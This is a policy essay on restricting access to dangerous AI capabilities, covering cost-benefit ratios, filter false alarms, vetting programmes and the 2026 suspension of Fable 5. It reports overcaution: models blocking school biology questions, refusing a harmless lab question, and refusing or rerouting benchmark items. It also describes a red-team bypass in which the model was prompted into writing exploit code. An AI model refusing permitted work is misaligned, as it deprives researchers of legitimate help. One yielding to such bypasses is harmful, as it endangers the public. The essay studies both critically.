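But free societies already restrict dangerous things for everyone because of a few people. In the United States, a business that buys commercial explosives needs a federal licence or permit. A laboratory that keeps certain dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, has to register with the government, which checks the people who will have access to them. Airports search every passenger because a few might be dangerous. Most quarry owners, virologists and passengers are harmless, and the rules don't imply otherwise. So restricting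 everyone because of a few people is not unjust in itself. Whether a rule is just depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it burdens everyone else.

But these rules mostly cover materials. Anyone can read about the chemistry of explosives or the genes of the Ebola virus. So the comparison supports restricting AI only if a model is more like the explosives than like a book. A chatbot that explains how vaccines work is close to a book. A system that breaks into a network when someone types a request does the work itself, so limiting it seems closer to licensing a dangerous tool than to censorship. Most help with biology falls somewhere in between, and people's claim to knowledge is hardest to dismiss in those cases.

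People who publish a dangerous model and people who want to restrict it both need a justification that reasonable people can accept. Publishing the model imposes a risk on others who never agreed to it and who might reasonably reject the belief that it will turn out well. But a restriction uses the force of the state against people who have harmed nobody, so it is fair to ask its supporters for evidence first, especially if they want it to be permanent.

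### Have advocates of openness changed their minds?

Zuckerberg has changed his position twice. In 2024 he wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune (2025). In a July 2025 letter about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Meta then kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run offline on a home computer, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it, according to Mynavi News' *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開 AIモデルのオープン化を再加速* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks.

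Zuckerberg's reasons may be partly commercial. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, and The Straits Times describes Meta as trying to strengthen its position in an expensive race. In his essay, Zuckerberg asks the US government to loosen restrictions on training data and argues against limits on distillation, both of which would help Meta. A commercial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's interest in selling access to closed models doesn't refute its warnings about open ones.

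The new position also has more caveats than the old one. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to give the government early versions of their models during training, so that it can fix critical systems before the public gets access. That would create a small adaptation buffer without delaying the release. He warns that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. In biology he favours controlling materials over controlling knowledge, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

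They have also changed their position slightly. In 2025 they wrote that better tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting these tools would be counterproductive unless that changed. In a later essay they wrote that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They still regard resilience as the better investment.

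On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg says that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. He writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy". Meta could change a model it hosts, but it can't recall the copies of Muse Glimmer that people have already downloaded. Waiting for examples is reasonable with fraud, where the first victims lose money and everyone else learns from it, but if the first example is an epidemic, people will die before Meta can adjust.

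## Who should get access, and by what rule?

Zuckerberg would tighten access to biological capabilities once harmful examples begin to emerge. Anyone who thinks that would be too late has to decide beforehand whether to restrict access, without knowing how likely the harm is, and then work out who should still have it.

### When is a restriction worth its cost?

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives examples of the three conditions mentioned earlier that strengthen the case for restricting a capability. Anderljung and Hazell think a restriction can be justified even if only some of these conditions hold.

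- Misuse could do a great deal of harm. An extreme example is DeepNude, an app that used AI to remove people's clothes in pictures. Anderljung and Hazell would rather it didn't exist, so they don't mind if a restriction makes it useless.
- Measures that act later do too little. It is hard to defend a city against a nuclear weapon, and threatening to retaliate risks escalation, so governments try to stop the weapons from spreading.
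- The restriction leaves honest users mostly alone. Commercial drones, for instance, hover when they cross certain preset boundaries, which hardly affects someone filming a wedding.

Anderljung and Hazell also propose a calculation for deciding how much harm justifies a restriction, which these conditions leave open. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the restriction's effect on misuse divided by its effect on legitimate use. (The paper's equation uses this definition, though one sentence inverts it.) If the product of the two ratios is greater than one, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it removes.

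Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 200 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio, which is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use, is then 0.2. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses a restriction stops divided by the share of legitimate uses it stops. A total ban stops every use, so its targetedness ratio is one, and it does five times as much damage as it prevents. A filter that stops 90% of misuses and 5% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 18. Multiplying 18 by the value ratio gives 3.6, so the filter prevents 3.6 times as much harm as it causes and is worth having, even though the ban is not.

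For a rare catastrophe, it is easier to ask how much a restriction must reduce the risk to pay for itself. Suppose the restriction costs $10 billion a year in lost benefits, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, including some value for the lives lost. Since $10 billion is 0.1% of $10 trillion, the restriction pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

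Whether it does so depends on p, the chance that a person with access attempts mass harm in a given year. The table uses the range for p suggested earlier and assumes that a million people have access, that the model raises an attempt's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and that the restriction removes all of this added risk.

| Chance that each person tries (p) | Attempts per year | Cut in the yearly chance of catastrophe | What the cut is worth per year |
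|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 1 percentage point | About $100 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 0.1 percentage points | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 0.001 percentage points | $100 million |

The same restriction is worth ten times its cost in the first row, as much as it costs in the middle row, and a hundredth of its cost in the last. If half of the blocked attackers found an equally good substitute, the restriction in the middle row would cost more than it is worth.

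### Expected value or precaution?

Someone who reasons by expected value weighs each row by how likely they think it is. If they give the first row a 10% chance and the last row 90%, the restriction is worth about $10.1 billion a year, just enough to cover its cost. So they might favour restriction even if they are 90% sure that the danger is negligible. At 95% they would oppose it, because it would be worth only about $5 billion a year.

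Someone who reasons by precaution would probably restrict in both cases. On this view, if a capability could plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe, the people who want to release it have to show that it is safe. This avoids inventing a probability, but nobody could meet a strict version of the standard, since no feasible study could show that p is as low as one in 100 million. Precaution can also be a reason not to restrict. A hospital that can't get a tool for finding flaws in its software might suffer a disastrous attack, and many people can die waiting for a delayed drug.

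Expected value has its own problem with extreme harms. If we count the end of civilization as a loss of thousands of times $10 trillion, even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any restriction, including Bostrom's neck tags. The calculation looks exact, but its result depends almost entirely on a guess.

How easily people could correct a mistake seems a good basis for choosing between expected value and precaution. A company that filters its hosted model too strictly or too loosely can adjust the filter next month. Expected value works reasonably well there because the company can revise its estimate as evidence comes in. Precaution is more appropriate when a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that might help someone start an epidemic, since nobody can undo the release or the epidemic.

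Restrictions should also have a review date, because they keep hindering honest users even after equally capable open models have removed most of the benefit of restricting access.

### One attacker in 100,000 users

Suppose 10 million people ask a model dual-use questions, and 100 of them are malicious. Even a filter that blocks 95% of the malicious users and only 1% of the others would block 95 malicious users and 99,999 innocent ones, or about 1,050 innocent users for each malicious one. A company that treated everyone its filter blocked as a suspect would nearly always be wrong.

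A better detection rate would hardly reduce the number of innocent people blocked for each attacker caught. A filter that caught all 100 attackers would still block 1,000 innocent people for each one, whereas halving the false alarm rate would halve that number. Even developers who care only about security have good reason to reduce false alarms, because a filter with fewer of them is easier to keep switched on.

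Even with this ratio, the filter can be worthwhile if the attacks it stops would have been harmful enough. If each wrongly blocked person loses $100 worth of time, stopping one attacker costs about $105,000. That is worthwhile to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe if the average attacker had more than about a 1 in 95 million chance of causing it. But if the attacker would probably have stolen $10,000 from a company, stopping them costs about ten times as much as the theft. A strict filter therefore makes much more sense for questions about contagious pathogens than about ordinary hacking.

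The example also assumes that the filter stops each attacker permanently. If an attacker could rephrase a request 20 times, and each version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that blocks one version will often block the next, but retrying still helps attackers, and it doesn't help honest users who give up after the first refusal.

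### How often do models refuse honest questions?

Anthropic's Fable 5 is the best-documented case of wrongful refusal, partly because the company chose to accept many wrongful refusals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the filter blocks anyway, so that someone who gets slightly past it still doesn't reach anything dangerous. The company made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. In biology, it started with a very broad filter and narrowed it later. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model until the filter was better.

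The published figures measure different things:

- According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic said that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The headline is misleading, since the figure covers all triggers and not only greetings, although a disease modeller did report being blocked when he typed "hello".
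- A pseudonymous tester at seconds0.pages.dev gave Fable 5 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. It blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120.
- OpenAI tested its models on questions about biological risks. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of them, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports. Some of those refusals were presumably right.

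The 5% and the 36% are compatible because most people never ask about biology, so the average over all sessions can be low even if a biologist triggers the filter every day. The 36% isn't a rate for biologists in general, because the tester deliberately chose subjects likely to trigger the filter and used only 15 questions from each. But a filter that blocks every question from a school biology test is plainly reacting to the subject rather than the danger.

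Newer versions are better in some areas. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests, in part because it now lets users look for software flaws as long as they don't write code to exploit them. Progress in biology has been less consistent. In September, a researcher and a molecular biologist colleague asked several models how a soap-like plant chemical helps laboratories remove human cells from patients' samples, which makes it easier to find an infection. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered. The biologist scored the answers from the best two open models at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

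That is one question, graded by the person who wrote it, so it is weak evidence about which model is best. It does show that an honest expert can turn to another model after a refusal. DeepSeek's complete answer cost five cents, and Opus 5.5's refusal cost half as much. If the open models are this good, the filter led a clinical researcher to switch suppliers, and an attacker would presumably have switched too.

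### Why Anthropic wants to vet biologists

Two people with opposite aims may type the same question, so a better filter can't solve the whole problem. For this reason, Anthropic decided in September 2026, after the five biology cases described earlier, that only vetted users should get its most advanced biological capabilities. It wants evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and enough stored data to notice misuse later.

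Vetting can restore access to many of the people a filter wrongly blocks. Suppose everyone blocked in the 10-million-user example applies for trusted access, and the check admits 90% of the honest applicants and 20% of the malicious ones. The number of innocent people blocked falls from about 100,000 to about 10,000. But 19 of the 95 blocked attackers also get in, so 24 attackers have the capability, including the five the filter missed. If only one honest person in ten applies, about 91,000 innocent people remain blocked and the same number of attackers get in. So an awkward application process can make a programme both unfair and less safe, because attackers have more reason to persist than honest users do.

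Checking intentions is also harder than checking documents. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the work's real purpose. They could have described their projects honestly, shown genuine papers and passed an interview. Checking their employer might have worked better, but only if the provider knew the employer's real purpose.

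Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits from a conclusion that favours hosted models with vetted customers over models that anyone can download. Its evidence shows that filters have limits, but not that vetting customers would work better.

### Who gets the less restricted models?

By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered the same underlying models with different limits for different people.

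| Model or programme | Who gets in | On what check | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, through Project Glasswing | Partners doing defensive security work | Anthropic's selection and, in June 2026, US government approval | Fable, the same model with stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals, with the offensive tiers reserved for organisations | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of the work | The standard filters |
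| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities | At first a limited group of testers | OpenAI's approval | GPT-6 Astra with those capabilities restricted |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Life-science organisations, and governments for approved uses | A legitimate mission, a credible use and internal controls | GPT-6 Astra, which refuses more biology questions |

Mythos was at first the most exclusive of these. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group in early 2026. In June, it gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. This gives large suppliers time to fix software that millions of people use, but a hospital or small company outside the group has to wait for those fixes and can't use the model on its own systems. The Cyber Verification Program is less exclusive, since individuals can apply.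 OpenAI offers looser cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

The clearest example of a split is in biology. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On the test of biological risks, it refused 9.4% of questions, about a third of Astra's rate, and got 78.3% right, compared with Astra's 63.3%. OpenAI says it still refuses to help make biological weapons. The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8% of questions, so vetted users now get more refusals than before.

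An organisation that wants GPT-Rosalind-6 also has to limit it to authorised staff and have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in an experiment, a publication or an important decision. These rules shift part of the vetting to the customer. That is sensible because a laboratory knows its own staff better than OpenAI does, but a laboratory that wants to misuse the model will not report itself. Governments have a separate route, limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

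Access has widened in other ways. In May OpenAI opened the original GPT-Rosalind to vetted biodefence developers and US government partners, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. In October it offered approved academic laboratories up to 30 free places for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says Google DeepMind will look to give the lab trusted access to Gemini models.

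None of these companies has published data that would show whether its vetting works, such as how many applicants it rejects, how many rejections it later reverses, and how many approved users turn out to be dangerous.

### Why did Fable 5 disappear for 18 days?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and had taken both offline by the night of 12 June because of the order against foreign nationals described earlier. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The order covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

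Researchers at Amazon, which is both Anthropic's largest investor and a competitor, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours After Becoming* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the government.

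The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details either, and that the government gave the company only verbal evidence.

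The government worried that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave nobody anything new. All eight of the other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

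If Anthropic's tests are right, the behaviour in Amazon's report added almost no risk, and suspending Fable could not have prevented much harm of that kind. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report. The government may also have worried about what else a bypass could unlock. Anthropic itself says that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a single method that unblocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The order looks like a mistake on the public evidence, but the government has published too little of its reasoning to be sure.

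On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users still bear the effects of a restriction whose original justification was weak.

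*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Someone familiar with the Fable order called it "a de-facto licensing regime" in the Axios article, and an administration official said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

### Who should make the decision?

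A developer knows its model best and can change a filter within days. It also earns money from releasing the model and takes the blame if something goes wrong, so it may be too lax before a launch and too strict after a scandal. Users may not know what it has restricted, in which case they can't contest it. When Fable 5 first came out, Anthropic obscured some of the occasions when its safeguards were active. Researchers objected, and the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026).

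Governments can act on secret intelligence and weigh harms to people who aren't customers. In democracies, they also answer to voters. But the Fable order shows how badly government intervention can go without a settled procedure. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that makes the process transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. A company under threat of such orders might take this position simply to make them more predictable, but predictability would benefit its customers too.

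Independent testers have less reason to favour either side, but they need proper access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several who could not fully evaluate Fable 5. The model refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model, and on one programming benchmark it did so every time. Some testers also withheld their questions because Anthropic would have stored them. An outside body that judges whether a restriction is reasonable would need access to the model without its filters, as the UK AI Security Institute has had with OpenAI's models.

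They would also need a common measure of how serious a problem is. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure if other models can do the same. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the score. Somebody else should approve the scale, because the companies writing it would have to follow it.

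Dividing the work of controlling access seems better than giving it all to one institution. A legislature could set the procedure and the level of risk that justifies a restriction, an independent body could test models against that level, and developers could run the filters and check applicants. The people who hear appeals should not work for the team that made the original decision.

Anthropic appealed the Fable order through phone calls, a public statement and more than two weeks of negotiation. It got its models back, but it also promised the government earlier access to new ones, staff to work alongside official testers, and a lot of computing power. If a filter closes a graduate student's account, the student can't offer anything comparable.

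A basic appeals process would be cheap. In the example with 10 million users, suppose one in ten of the 100,000 wrongly blocked people appeals, and each case takes a reviewer half an hour. That comes to 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time staff. The reviewer should give a reason within a fixed time, and the company should publish how often it reverses a decision. Some reasons would have to be vague, because explaining exactly what triggered a biology filter could teach an attacker how to avoid it. Anderljung and Hazell make the same point about speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are.

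### What does it cost to prove who you are?

A user who passes an identity check loses some privacy even if nothing goes wrong. The provider can link a real name to months of questions about software flaws or viruses. A thief would find such records valuable, and so might a government looking for dissidents. People who never asked for special access also lose some privacy. Anthropic decided to keep data from all Fable users for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this had real costs with customers.

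Providers can reduce this loss of privacy. Anthropic has announced a system that stores the data on customer-controlled computers, and until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. These options mainly help large organisations. Individuals who want to keep their questions private must still choose between being monitored and using an open-weight model, which may be the wrong incentive if the aim is to keep dangerous work where somebody can see it.

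Checks are hardest on people in poorer countries. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and many more have documents that a foreign company may not be able to verify. With one of OpenAI's free places, a small university laboratory doesn't have to pay for GPT-Rosalind, but it still has to show that it has proper governance and access controls, which is much easier with a compliance department.

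A rule based on nationality can exclude people no matter what documents they have. The June order treated a hospital in Canada the same as a hostile intelligence service, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Companies may now have to know their users' citizenship in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this. Such controls would let a company obey the next order without cutting off everyone, but they would also make it much easier for a government to cut off foreigners, because Americans would keep their access.

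Excluding poorer countries can also make everybody less safe. If a laboratory in a country with frequent outbreaks can't use the best models, it may take longer to identify a new virus, giving the virus more time to spread to countries that have access. A health ministry or scientific society could vouch for laboratories whose papers a company in California can't assess. That would help many honest researchers, but a state with a weapons programme could vouch for its scientists too.
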